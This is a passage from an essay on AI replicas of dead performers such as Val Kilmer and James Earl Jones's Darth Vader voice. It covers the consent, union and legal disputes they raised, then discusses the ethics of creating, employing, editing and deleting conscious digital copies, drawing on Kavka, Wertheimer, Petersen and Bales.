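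A three-minute clip released that month divided viewers. Outlaw (2026), in *Full Scene of AI-Generated Val Kilmer Called "Impressive" By Some*, noticed none of the usual visual mistakes, such as extra fingers. One viewer found the acting "empty and soulless", while others said they would not have known the difference. The A.V. Club called the replica a "hollow mimic". Comments on a free clip are weak evidence of whether people will pay to watch the film.

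### What Kilmer had agreed to

Kilmer wanted the part. After cancer treatment damaged his voice, he had worked with the company Sonantic on an AI-generated one, which he called "an incredibly special gift". His daughter Mercedes said that he was optimistic about new technologies.

Outlaw writes that Kilmer approved the AI performance after AI helped him to speak in the 2022 film "Top Gun: Maverick". But the film's distributor, Paramount, told Fortune that the production had not used AI, and Taylor (2022) carries a correction on this point. John Voorhees told Good Morning America (2026) that Kilmer had given "this permission, this blessing, to fulfill this character". Kilmer's agreement to play the character is well documented, but agreeing to play a character is different from agreeing to let somebody else generate the performance. An actor on set can argue with the director about how to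 play a scene, or refuse to do it. The artificial voice also differed from a generated performance, because Kilmer chose the words.

The family's consent was therefore the one that counted. They knew him well and may be right about what he would have wanted, but they were also paid for saying yes. The actor Jackson Rathbone publicly accused Mercedes Kilmer of profiting from her father's death. The accusation was harsh, since there is no sign that she was insincere, but any heir who is paid for permission has the same conflict of interest.

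Performers can reduce the guesswork by recording their wishes. RSL Media, a nonprofit that the actor Cate Blanchett co-founded, planned to open a public registry in June 2026 where people can grant or withhold permission for AI uses. The registry is close to the "digital DNR" that Divon proposed, but it can't help anyone who died before signing up.

### Whose performance it is

Coerte Voorhees said that Kilmer had "influenced" the result, but stopped short of calling it a Val Kilmer performance. In a Vanity Fair interview excerpted alongside Lang's article, he also said he had learned to let the AI do as much as possible by itself, because its ideas were often better than his. In some scenes the replica speaks 1920s Navajo, a language Kilmer did not speak.

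Kilmer contributed his face, his voice and many mannerisms, including his grin and narrow stare. A director and a general model determined how they were used. The persona experiments had a similar result, with the dead or absent person supplying the manner and the model supplying much of the ability. The film is good evidence that producers will pay for a dead man's likeness, but hardly evidence that anyone has recovered his skill as an actor.

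The brothers compared the replica to an actor playing a historical figure, as Kilmer once played the late singer Jim Morrison. But Kilmer earned the fee for playing Morrison, while his estate received the fee for the replica and no living actor got the part.

### Whether another actor lost the job

The filmmakers could have recast Father Fintan in 2020, but they chose to shoot without the character. By the time they changed their minds, they could not afford to film again. "Normally we would just recast an actor," Coerte Voorhees says in *As Deep as the Grave*, an article on the critic Emanuel Levy's website. By his account, the alternative to the replica was a film without Father Fintan, so no other actor lost anything.

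The shortage of money explains why the brothers generated the scenes, but not why they generated Kilmer. They could have paid a living actor for the use of his face and voice and made the scenes the same way. That actor could also have told them when his replica did something he never would. They wanted Kilmer, which is a good artistic reason for choosing him.

Even a rule that producers must pay as much for replicas as for living actors might not protect the living. Joy Press pointed out in Vanity Fair that a producer might pay the same fee for a replica and still save a lot, because there is no crew to pay for a week in New Mexico. Suppose, with invented figures, that an actor charges $50,000, a week of filming costs $200,000, and generating the scenes costs $5,000. At the same fee, using the living actor costs $250,000 in total and using the replica costs $55,000. The estate would have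 to charge more than $245,000 before filming the living actor became cheaper.

In this example most of the saving comes from the crew, whose consent isn't needed. Coerte Voorhees thinks directors who now feel lucky to make one film a year will be able to make ten. That could mean more parts as well as fewer days on set. But his brother expects filming with a live cast and crew to become a niche, like theatre. If he is right, many of the extra parts may not go to people.

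### Darth Vader's voice in Fortnite

James Earl Jones, the original voice of Darth Vader in the Star Wars films, arranged for his voice to be used before he died in 2024. Carcasole reports in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite* that Jones signed a deal letting the company Respeecher use his archived voice work in cases like the Vader in Fortnite, a video game made by Epic Games. Gaming Amigos says he gave permission to Disney, which owns Star Wars. Jones's family publicly supported the Fortnite version of Vader.

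Epic introduced this character in May 2025. Players could talk to Vader, who answered in a voice that software generated from Jones's. On 19 May SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that investigates unfair treatment of workers and unions. The charge was against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary that had signed a contract with the union. Newsday reported that the union alleged Llama had "failed and refused to bargain in good faith" over the previous six months by using AI voices to replace work covered by the contract without notifying the union or giving it a chance to negotiate.

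SAG-AFTRA did not dispute Jones's consent, and its statement welcomed the right of members and their estates to control their replicas. The union objected on behalf of other members, including the actors who used to imitate Vader's rhythm and tone in video games. The law firm Proskauer concluded that the dispute was about the process, not the technology. Jones's consent to license his own voice could not waive other actors' right to have their union bargain for them.

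It is unclear how much work these actors lost. According to Bloomberg Law, the union thought the AI would take away work its members had traditionally done. A voice actor can record a few hundred lines but cannot hold a separate conversation with every player, so much of what the AI did had never been anyone's job. But without the AI, Epic might have hired someone to record those lines, and the union's case is strongest for that smaller job.

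Epic did not give up the technology after the charge, which is only an allegation. In April 2026 the company announced Conversations, a feature that builds on the AI Vader and lets people who design their own areas of Fortnite add characters that talk with players. These characters don't have to sound like Jones or any other real person. If they don't, no estate has to agree and no heir receives anything, but a voice actor may still lose a job.

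### Who can bargain

Jones had the best position of any dead performer in these cases because he negotiated while he was alive. He could ask for money, set conditions or refuse, but he could not foresee every later use. Kilmer's family could at least look at a finished scene before the public saw it. A Vader who answers players has no lines until somebody talks to him, so an estate can approve general limits but not the script.

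An estate's bargaining power depends on how easily the producer can do without it. A director who wants Val Kilmer has to deal with his estate, but one who wants any handsome star of the 1990s can approach several estates, and those willing to accept the least will hold down the fee for the rest. Hanson's argument about contract lawyers also applies here, although famous people are much less interchangeable than lawyers. John Voorhees already suggests that other celebrities' estates might benefit from films like his.

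Living actors bargain through the union, which also speaks for the estates they compete with. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an actor who imitates Vader would charge $4,000 for a set of lines, and generating them from Jones's voice costs $500. The producer saves money if the estate asks for less than $3,500. If the producer and the estate settle on $2,000, the producer saves $1,500 and the actor loses a $4,000 job. The union cannot fully satisfy both the actor and the estate. It could ask for a minimum replica fee of $3,500, which would remove the saving, but then the estate might get no work.

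The union can sometimes decide whether a dead performer may be replicated. *An AI-rendered Val Kilmer will posthumously appear in a new film* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the union's guidance, which requires the producer to get permission from "an authorized representative or the union" if the performer died without consenting. The wording implies that consent given in life remains valid. If the performer didn't consent and has no representative, the union may have to decide whether to allow a replica that could compete with its living members, which would give it a reason to refuse even if the performer would have loved the idea.

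### The union's contract

Members of SAG-AFTRA ratified a new film and television contract in June 2026. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of votes were in favour on a turnout of about 19 per cent, so roughly 17 per cent of eligible members voted for it. The contract lasts four years instead of the usual three. Union leaders said it protects members against synthetic actors, which are performers created entirely by AI. According to Libnanews' *Répliques numériques à Hollywood* (2026), the contract treats capturing a face, using the replica and dubbing as separate matters.

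Producers can't scan a dead actor on set, so they have to build the replica from existing material. The deal that followed the 2023 actors' strike classes such replicas as "Independently Created Digital Replicas". According to The Mary Sue's *Jackson Rathbone repulsed by Val Kilmer’s AI resurrection in new movie*, a producer needs only the consent of the family and estate to make one of a dead performer.

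The Express Tribune's *Jackson Rathbone slams Val Kilmer AI film appearance amid ethics debate* quotes Rathbone as writing, "Hey SAG-AFTRA, about that strike we had, you owe us an explanation." The union had said in March 2026 that its contract and state law both required the estate's consent, and that it understood from news reports that Kilmer's family had agreed. The film therefore appears to have followed the rules. Rathbone's objection is really to rules that let a family approve something other actors went on strike to limit.

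The contract binds only producers who have signed it, so Vik's firm, which never signed, has no duties under it. A producer who breaches the contract faces a dispute with the union, not a fixed fine.

### State and federal law

California has the stricter of the two main state laws. The legislature passed Assembly Bill 1836 in August 2024, and it took effect the following January. According to SAG-AFTRA, anyone using a digital replica of a dead performer in a film, television show, video game, audiobook or sound recording must first get the estate's consent. The right lasts for 70 years after death, so Kilmer's runs until 2095. Anyone who uses a replica without permission owes the rights holders $10,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The law makes exceptions for uses such as news, scholarship and satire.

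The penalty may not deter a large company. If a court measures the heirs' loss by the fee they would have charged, a producer who gets caught might pay little more than one who asked permission first. The risk of having to withdraw a finished film is probably a better deterrent, since it could cost millions.

New York's right lasts 40 years after death and applies to people who lived in the state when they died. The minimum damages are $2,000, and heirs can also claim the profits from the unauthorised use. Under the original law, which took effect in 2021, a producer could avoid liability for using a replica in a fictional role by adding a conspicuous disclaimer. New York amended the law in December 2025 to require prior consent.

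The United States has no equivalent federal law, as The Mary Sue noted during the Kilmer dispute. The NO FAKES bill would give people an inheritable right to control replicas of their voice and likeness. SAG-AFTRA says the bill was introduced in the Senate in July 2024 and lists the Motion Picture Association, IBM and OpenAI among its supporters. That version lapsed when the Congress ended, and its sponsors introduced another in April 2025. The new version will also lapse if the present Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

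By late 2026, 5,000 members of the British actors' union Equity, including Ian McKellen and Olivia Colman, had signed an open letter asking the culture secretary for "personality rights", according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026). These rights would cover a person's voice, appearance, movements and mannerisms, for the public as well as for performers. Equity's film and television members were also voting on an agreement with producers that includes protections on digital scanning. The letter mainly concerns malicious replicas of living people. A right to stop these would help the dead only if it continued after death and somebody could enforce it.

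### Why Vik would not be covered

These laws protect a likeness that can be sold. California's law covers people whose name, voice or appearance had commercial value when they died, or gained it because they died. New York's rule on replicas covers people who regularly earned money by acting, singing, dancing or playing an instrument. Vik was not a performer and her voice had no commercial value when she died, so probably neither would cover her.

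Vik's sister might have no standing even if Vik had been famous. In California, someone can leave these rights to anybody by contract, trust or will. Otherwise they pass to a spouse, children or grandchildren, or to parents if there are none of these. Sisters are not on the list. If nobody on it is alive and the dead person made no arrangements, the rights end.

The use also matters, because California's rule on replicas applies to audiovisual works and sound recordings. If Vik's firm made a training film with her face, her heirs might have a claim, provided that her likeness counted as valuable. They would have no claim under this rule if forty copies of her inspected dams and sent in written reports, since there would be no film or recording.

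Her skill has even less protection. The firm could give the copies another name and voice and keep everything it had recovered of how she judged a gate. Similarly, a studio might train a model on Kilmer's timing and give it an invented face. The replica laws would barely cover either, just as they don't prevent fine-tuned imitations of authors' prose. Equity's proposal goes somewhat further by covering mannerisms and movements, but these don't include judgement.

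This gap exists because actors have always learned from earlier actors, and engineers from earlier engineers. If Vik's heirs owned her way of listening to a gate, they might be able to charge every trainee she taught. A law that covered only machines would avoid this, but courts would have to work out how much of a model's ability came from her. That would be very difficult if the model had also learned from thousands of other engineers.

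### The estate as a representative

Nothing suggests that the Kilmer replica or the Fortnite Vader has feelings, so the present rules don't need to consider the replica's interests, but the same rules would work badly for a copy that could suffer.

A guardian must act in the child's interest, and a court can remove one who neglects the child, but an executor's duties are to the heirs. If an estate licensed a conscious copy of Kilmer to a studio, the heirs would earn money only while he worked, and they would have no legal duty to ask whether he wanted to. He could be the only one who knew what the work was like, yet he would have no part in the negotiation. The union could speak for him only if it accepted him as a member, and actors who compete with him for work would vote on its demands.

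The time limit would also be odd for a conscious copy, because from 2095 on anyone could make one of Kilmer without asking even his great-grandchildren. The limit makes sense for a likeness, since by then few people who knew him will be alive and the public can reasonably expect to use old images freely.

Withdrawing consent could be worse for the copy than giving it. If heirs find that a studio has used a replica without permission, the natural remedy is to make the studio stop using the replica and delete it. Deletion does no harm to a file of images and recordings, but a conscious copy of Kilmer might have objected to the work and still not want his children to win the case, because it could then be deleted.

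## Kavka's slave child and the wrong of creating someone to work

A conscious copy who hates her job but does not want to be deleted is much like the boy in a thought experiment by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), Kavka imagined a wealthy man who pays a couple $50,000 to conceive a child and hand him over at birth as a slave. The couple had no other plans to have children. Once they sign the contract, nothing they do can free the boy. His life is hard but still worth living, and he might have accepted it if someone could have asked him beforehand.

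Kavka called the couple's choice outrageous, and most people would agree, but it is much harder to say how the couple harmed the boy. Harming someone usually means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the couple had refused the money, the boy would not have grown up free, because he would never have existed. Any child they had later would almost certainly have come from a different egg and sperm, and so would have been somebody else.

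Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces it to an obvious-sounding principle, in Derek Parfit's words, that "what is bad must be bad for someone". The boy's life as a slave is no worse for him than never existing, and everyone else involved gains. David Boonin accepts the principle and concludes that such choices are not wrong. He thinks people resist this conclusion because a bad life is nearly always a sign that somebody made it worse, and they forget that this case is an exception. But many philosophers who recognize the exception still think the couple did wrong.

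Kavka's own answer has two parts, which Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, develops into a theory of what people owe to future generations. First, the boy's life is "restricted", meaning that it falls below a minimum everyone should have, which includes taking part in the main activities of human life. Second, the couple abuse their power over whether he exists by imposing extortionate terms. He might have accepted them, but only because nobody else could offer him a life.

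A copy of Hanne Vik who exists for one hour and spends it listening to a spillway gate has a restricted life, even if that hour is pleasant. A copy who works ordinary days and sees her sister at weekends might be above the minimum, in which case any complaint on her behalf would have to be about the price.

### If the worker is somebody new

Suppose Vik's firm builds a conscious reconstruction that is too unlike her to be the same person. The firm can then argue, as the couple could, that this worker would otherwise never have existed.

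The excuse that the person would otherwise never have existed is weaker for software than for children. Melinda Roberts argues that the couple could have refused the contract and still conceived at the same moment, which would have produced the same boy, but free. Before they chose, his chance of existing was tiny either way. Critics dispute her reasoning, but starting a person from a saved template doesn't depend on chance. The firm can start the same file as an unpaid inspector or as a free woman with a bank account, and the same person will wake up, so she is unfree only because the firm did not want to pay for her freedom.

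The excuse is stronger if the firm generated several minds that fit Vik's archive and kept the most obedient one. If the firm had wanted a free colleague, it might have kept a different mind, and this worker would not exist.

Another reply to the puzzle is that the boy has a right not to be born a slave, and that violating a right can be wrong even when it leaves somebody better off. In James Woodward's example, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat because of Smith's race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, so the refusal saves Smith's life, but the agent has still wronged him. Parfit objected that people can waive their rights. If the boy would gladly give up his freedom to exist, perhaps others should treat him as having done so, just as a surgeon may open the chest of an unconscious patient who needs the operation.

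Rendall answers with Arthur Kuflik's example of a housing shortage. A thousand people want ten flats. If tenants may waive their right to a habitable home, the flats go to the ten people who will put up with the worst conditions. Those ten are glad they could waive the right, since otherwise somebody else would have moved in, but landlords do better than they should and tenants as a class do worse. The law therefore often doesn't let tenants waive the right, and Rendall thinks future people should not be able to waive their rights either.

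The analogy is imperfect because the 990 rejected tenants are real people with nowhere to live, while a child who is never conceived does not exist. But it fits copying rather well, since an employer who can choose among many possible workers will choose the one who asks for least. If waivers counted, the firm would have an incentive to build people who waive everything.

The appeal to rights may imply that too many acts are wrong. If an enslaved couple have a child who is certain to be a slave, few people would blame them, although their child has the same right as the boy. Perhaps this is because they do not profit from the child's slavery. Similarly, Vik's sister might be able to bring Vik back only on the firm's computers and on its terms. If the sister takes no money and would free the copy if she could, it seems fairer to blame the firm.

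### If the worker is Vik

If the copy really is Vik, she does not owe her existence to the firm's plan. She had already lived for sixty-eight years, and for most of them she could resign, go home in the evening or turn down a job. The non-identity problem no longer arises, because the firm can make her worse off than she was in that life.

The firm could still argue, perhaps correctly, that working is better than being dead. But a hospital that restarts an engineer's heart does not acquire her labour, however glad she is to be alive. It may bill her, but she decides how to earn the money.

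Vik's earlier wishes also matter more if the person brought back is Vik herself. If she never wanted to come back, she would discover that somebody had overruled her, whereas a new person built from her records might read about that wish and feel only curiosity.

Running forty copies makes the two cases harder to separate. Two copies cannot both be the same individual as Vik, because they would then be the same individual as each other, and one may be in Norway while the other is in Peru. On this strict view of identity, at least thirty-nine of the forty are new people. Yet all forty remember Vik's kitchen and her right to resign, so each would experience the job as losing a freedom she used to have, even if she is a new person who never had it.

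### Permission to revive, employ and copy

Vik might have left written permission. If she agreed only to be revived, she did not agree to work, just as a patient who agrees to surgery does not agree to clean the ward afterwards. Agreeing to work again would not cover being copied either. Forty copies of Vik could not all move in with her sister, and someone who would happily return to her old job might be horrified to meet thirty-nine other people with an equal claim to her life.

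Permission also goes out of date. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, argue that asking for consent only when a recreation is made ignores what happens to it later. The provider may change the model, relatives may inherit control of the recreation, or it may reach an audience the dead person never expected. They examined the public documents of 93 systems, including memorial services, chatbots of the dead and voice-cloning tools, and for 82 systems found little about consent or who had authority over the recreation. Some companies may have good procedures that they do not publish, but Vik's sister could not find that out from the website.

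The kind of use matters too. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, note that someone might not mind her family reading her diary after her death but object to an AI using it to write new statements in her name. They want a recreation to have consent from both the dead person and the living people who will talk to it. This makes sense for a chatbot that feels nothing, but a conscious worker would be a third party, and the requirement leaves out its consent.

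Suppose Vik had signed a contract that explicitly covered revival, unpaid work and forty copies, in return for a large fee paid while she was alive. If a copy is Vik, she made the promise herself, though few courts today would enforce a promise to work forever with no right to quit. If the copy is a new person, then Vik, like Kavka's couple, sold another person's freedom.

Without a contract, the firm might appeal to presumed consent, which allows a doctor to treat an unconscious stranger. Doctors can rely on it because nearly everybody wants to survive an accident, there is no time to ask, and the patient can refuse more treatment when she wakes up. Very few people have arranged to be revived after death, and hardly any have considered being copied. There is no emergency either, because the archive can wait. And a copy cannot meaningfully refuse if the firm deletes her for refusing.

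### A bargain that is better than deletion

Suppose the firm offers a running copy of Vik a choice between inspecting gates without pay and being deleted. She chooses to work. Both she and the firm are better off than if she had refused, so it is not obvious what she has to complain about.

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) notes that the victim can still benefit. In Alan Wertheimer's example, a doctor overcharges for a life-saving operation. The patient gains more than the doctor, but the doctor still exploits her by taking too much of the benefit. John Locke similarly argued that if anchors usually sell for £100, it is unjust to charge £5,000 to the captain of a ship in distress, even though the captain would pay it.

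An employer might object that because it had no duty to offer a deal, an offer that helps both sides cannot be wrong. Richard's *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* calls this the nonworseness claim. Wertheimer replies with the example of marriage, and Rendall applies that reply to the slave child. Nobody has to marry, but a husband who leaves all the housework to his wife cannot defend himself by saying that she prefers this marriage to none. Once two people create a benefit together, each owes the other a fair share.

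Wertheimer decides what is fair by asking how a competitive market would have divided the benefit, as Kuyumcuoğlu explains in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*. In the earlier example, only Vik's template could hear a failing gate. Dam owners paid $50 an hour for each copy, the hardware cost $2, and the firm kept the remaining $48. Wertheimer's test gives opposite answers here depending on which market one imagines. If several firms had to compete for the same forty copies, they would bid the wage up towards $48. But if those firms could make their own copies, the price of an inspection would fall towards $2 and the copies would get almost nothing.

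A subsistence wage would pass Wertheimer's test in Hanson's market for contract lawyers, because it is the competitive wage there. Kuyumcuoğlu reports that the philosopher Ruth Sample considers the test conservative. Hanson's lawyers illustrate the problem, since comparing their pay with the market wage gives no reason to object to the market itself.

The threat of deletion is wrong for the simpler reason that the firm is offering to save the copy from the firm itself. It started her and controls whether she continues, whereas the doctor did not cause the patient's illness and Locke's merchant did not cause the storm. The copy is better off accepting the deal, but so is the victim of a robber who says "your money or your life."

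The firm may answer that the copy would never have existed without it. That bears on whether the firm should have created her, but she now exists and has a future to lose. Parents who were free not to have a child still may not make the child's meals depend on unpaid work. A copy who thinks deletion is no worse than forgetting a party would lose less by being deleted, but threatening her with deletion would not work very well.

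If the firm owes a copy continued life, hourly restarts become extremely expensive. Running one copy around the clock at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year. Forty computers that start a new Vik every hour produce about 350,000 copies in a year, and keeping all those copies running would cost about $6 billion a year. Running them a thousand times more slowly would cut the cost to about $6 million, which is still more than the firm would earn from forty ordinary copies.

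### Servants who want to serve

All of these complaints assume that the copy would rather do something else. *The ethics of robot servitude* (Petersen, 2007) defends building intelligent robots that want to do chores people dislike. Petersen agrees that slavery is wrong but says that someone is a slave only if she works against her will. Retrievers love to fetch because people bred them that way, and it seems unkind to stop them. A robot could love clean laundry in the same way, and Petersen thinks this would be no more arbitrary than the human taste for tea.

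The usual objection is that breeding humans who love menial work, like the Deltas in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, would be repulsive. Petersen replies that it is surprisingly difficult to say why, and uses the non-identity problem to defend servitude. A Delta may have a less fulfilling life than a philosopher, but nobody turned a philosopher into a Delta, because the philosopher would have been a different person.

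Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, are especially worried about human-level AI designed to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its makers' benefit. A mind that would give up its existence to spare somebody a small inconvenience does not seem to recognise that it matters as much as that person does. Schwitzgebel and Garza want such minds to be free to explore values other than those their designers gave them.

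Their objection is strongest when the sacrifice is extreme. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, objects to creating even comfortable servants, arguing that it impairs their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves. The servants in his argument are happy, never do anything immoral and may leave whenever they like. They have wanted to serve since they first existed, so nobody has overwritten an earlier wish.

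One of Bales's reasons is that all the servants' goals depend on someone else's. The servant vacuums because a human wants a clean floor, and would stop caring about the floor if the human did. Bales compares this to Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and devotes herself entirely to serving him. His other reason is that the creator chose the servant's desires for the creator's own benefit and made them too deep for the servant to give up. People do not choose their first desires either, but usually nobody designed those people as tools.

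Bales rejects the comparison with retrievers because a dog has many desires unrelated to people, and a less sophisticated mind may need a different kind of respect. He also denies that an act must make someone worse off to be wrong. If a husband secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier, she may be no worse off, but he should not have done it. Bales admits he might be wrong to assume artificial minds need the same autonomy as humans.

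His argument is less effective against employing an unedited Vik. She has a sister, strong opinions and probably plans of her own. She inspected dams for forty years because she cared whether they held, long before anybody had a reason to design that interest. If she enjoys the work and can leave, employing her is much easier to defend than creating a robot to do laundry, though she may also want a salary and holidays.

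### Editing a dead person to enjoy the job

The firm could avoid paying for either by editing Vik until she no longer wants them. Petersen's defence does not cover this if the copy is Vik, because he calls it "uncontroversially wrong" to give an existing person servile desires against her will. It might cover the edit if the copy is a new person who begins to exist only afterwards. The firm would therefore prefer to argue in court that the copy is a new person, while still billing clients for the work of Hanne Vik.

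Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student, while Beth is more relaxed and thriving in her own way. The dean hypnotises Beth until her mind is much the same as Ann's. Both women now work hard and want to, but it is natural to think that only Ann governs herself. An edited Vik would be in Beth's position, even if he felt the same way about gates as a naturally tireless inspector.

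Editing might still make the copies' lives better. If forty copies are going to inspect dams regardless, it is better that they enjoy it than suffer. But the firm chose to start them, and it could have prevented the suffering by leaving them off. Editing also makes the wrong harder to discover, because an edited copy will sincerely say that she loves her job, when an unedited one can tell a visitor that she wants to stop.

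Vik could agree to an edit, as a living inspector with a fear of heights might take a drug before climbing a dam. Her agreement would mean little if she could not refuse and go on existing, or if the firm could keep restarting her until she said yes.

It is fairly clear what counts as an edit to a brain scan, because the edited version can be compared with the original. A reconstruction from records has gaps that the builders must fill. If nothing in the archive shows whether Vik minded night shifts, a copy who doesn't mind them hasn't lost any desire Vik is known to have had. But if Vik's emails show her counting the days to retirement, a copy who never wants to retire contradicts the evidence. If the builders fill every gap with whatever suits the firm, they come close to designing one of Bales's servants and giving it Vik's memories.

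### If the copies feel nothing

If the copies are not conscious, the firm cannot enslave or exploit them, and the only possible victim of the work itself is the original Vik, who is dead.

Epicurus argued that death cannot harm us, because it is never present while we exist. The same reasoning applies to anything that happens after we die. When a persona approves a dangerous gate in Vik's name, Vik no longer exists to suffer from it.

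George Pitcher answered this argument in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984). He distinguished the dead person as she is now, who may be only ashes, from the living person she once was. Nobody can harm ashes, but a later event can harm the living person by defeating something she cared about. The event does not have to change the past to do this. If the world ended during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, Pitcher wrote, it would be true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. In the same way, the bad gate would make it true that Vik, while she was alive, was building a reputation that her firm would ruin.

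Joel Feinberg adopted this account in *Harm to Others* (1984). He understood harm as a setback to someone's interests, which he thought could happen without the person knowing. If people in a distant town believe a vicious lie about you, your interest in your good name is set back even if you never find out. Feinberg thought that some interests survive their owner's death in the same way.

The account implies, oddly, that Vik was already in a harmed condition at fifty, when her reputation was excellent and language models did not exist. Feinberg accepted that this could be true without anyone being able to know it. A critic can reply that a harm is not much of a harm if nobody could detect it and it made no difference to any day of her life. The critic can still say that promises to the dead matter because living people want to be able to rely on such promises themselves.

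Even on Pitcher's view, the firm harms Vik only if it defeats something she cared about. Spitale and Germani describe how the Chinese company SenseTime used a digital clone of its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, to give a speech months after he died. He might have been delighted. An anonymous model that learned from Vik's reports could even advance her interests if it kept dams from failing, since she spent her life trying to do that. A persona that uses her name to say things she would never have said is more likely to harm her. If the copies aren't conscious, Vik is the only possible victim, so the number of copies matters less than what people believe she said.

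### What a guardian would need

The article *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial…* argues that the law should permit building servile artificial persons even if it is wrong, because the wrong is not enough to justify making it a crime. A state could accept this and still protect conscious workers once they exist, just as it protects children without licensing their parents.

Spitale and Germani recommend stewardship by the family or estate. That may suit a memorial chatbot, but heirs who profit from a conscious copy's work should not represent her. Shi and DiFranzo would let anyone with a legitimate stake ask for notice, review or correction, without giving every claimant a veto. Vik's sister could then raise concerns, but someone else would have to decide what to do.

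Another copy of Vik would understand the workers better than anyone. She would know that Vik called a gate "acceptable" when it worried her, and she would notice if a copy used the same word about her own life. But if the firm had chosen the template for its obedience, she would be obedient too. A court could instead appoint an independent guardian, whose pay did not depend on the firm or the number of copies, and let an unedited copy of Vik advise the guardian.

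The guardian would need to know that the copies existed, so the firm would have to register its templates and record every start, edit and deletion. The guardian would also need to speak to the copies in private and tell them the truth, because a Vik who thinks she is alive and that this is an ordinary Tuesday cannot say whether she minds being dead and copied.

A guardian could easily interview forty long-running copies. If the copies were restarted every hour, spending an hour with each new Vik would take about 175 full-time guardians, and the interview would last her entire life. So the guardian would have to examine the template and the proposed work in advance and have the power to forbid them.

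Freeing one copy would achieve little if the firm could start another from the same file, so the guardian would need the power to block new copies and edits. If a copy refused to work, the guardian would need to move her to a computer the firm did not control, or at least pause and store her so that somebody could restart her later.

The law could require the firm to set aside money for that computer before it starts a copy. At 4 per cent interest, it takes a deposit of $438,000 to fund $17,520 of hardware a year indefinitely, or about $17.5 million for forty copies. If Vik's template earned the $3.84 million a year in the earlier example, the firm could recover this in less than five years. An employer who makes five cents an hour from each copied contract lawyer would earn $100 a year per copy and could never afford the deposit. If the law required it in that trade, nobody would make the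 copies. Hanson would count their missing lives as a loss, though nobody would exist to suffer it.
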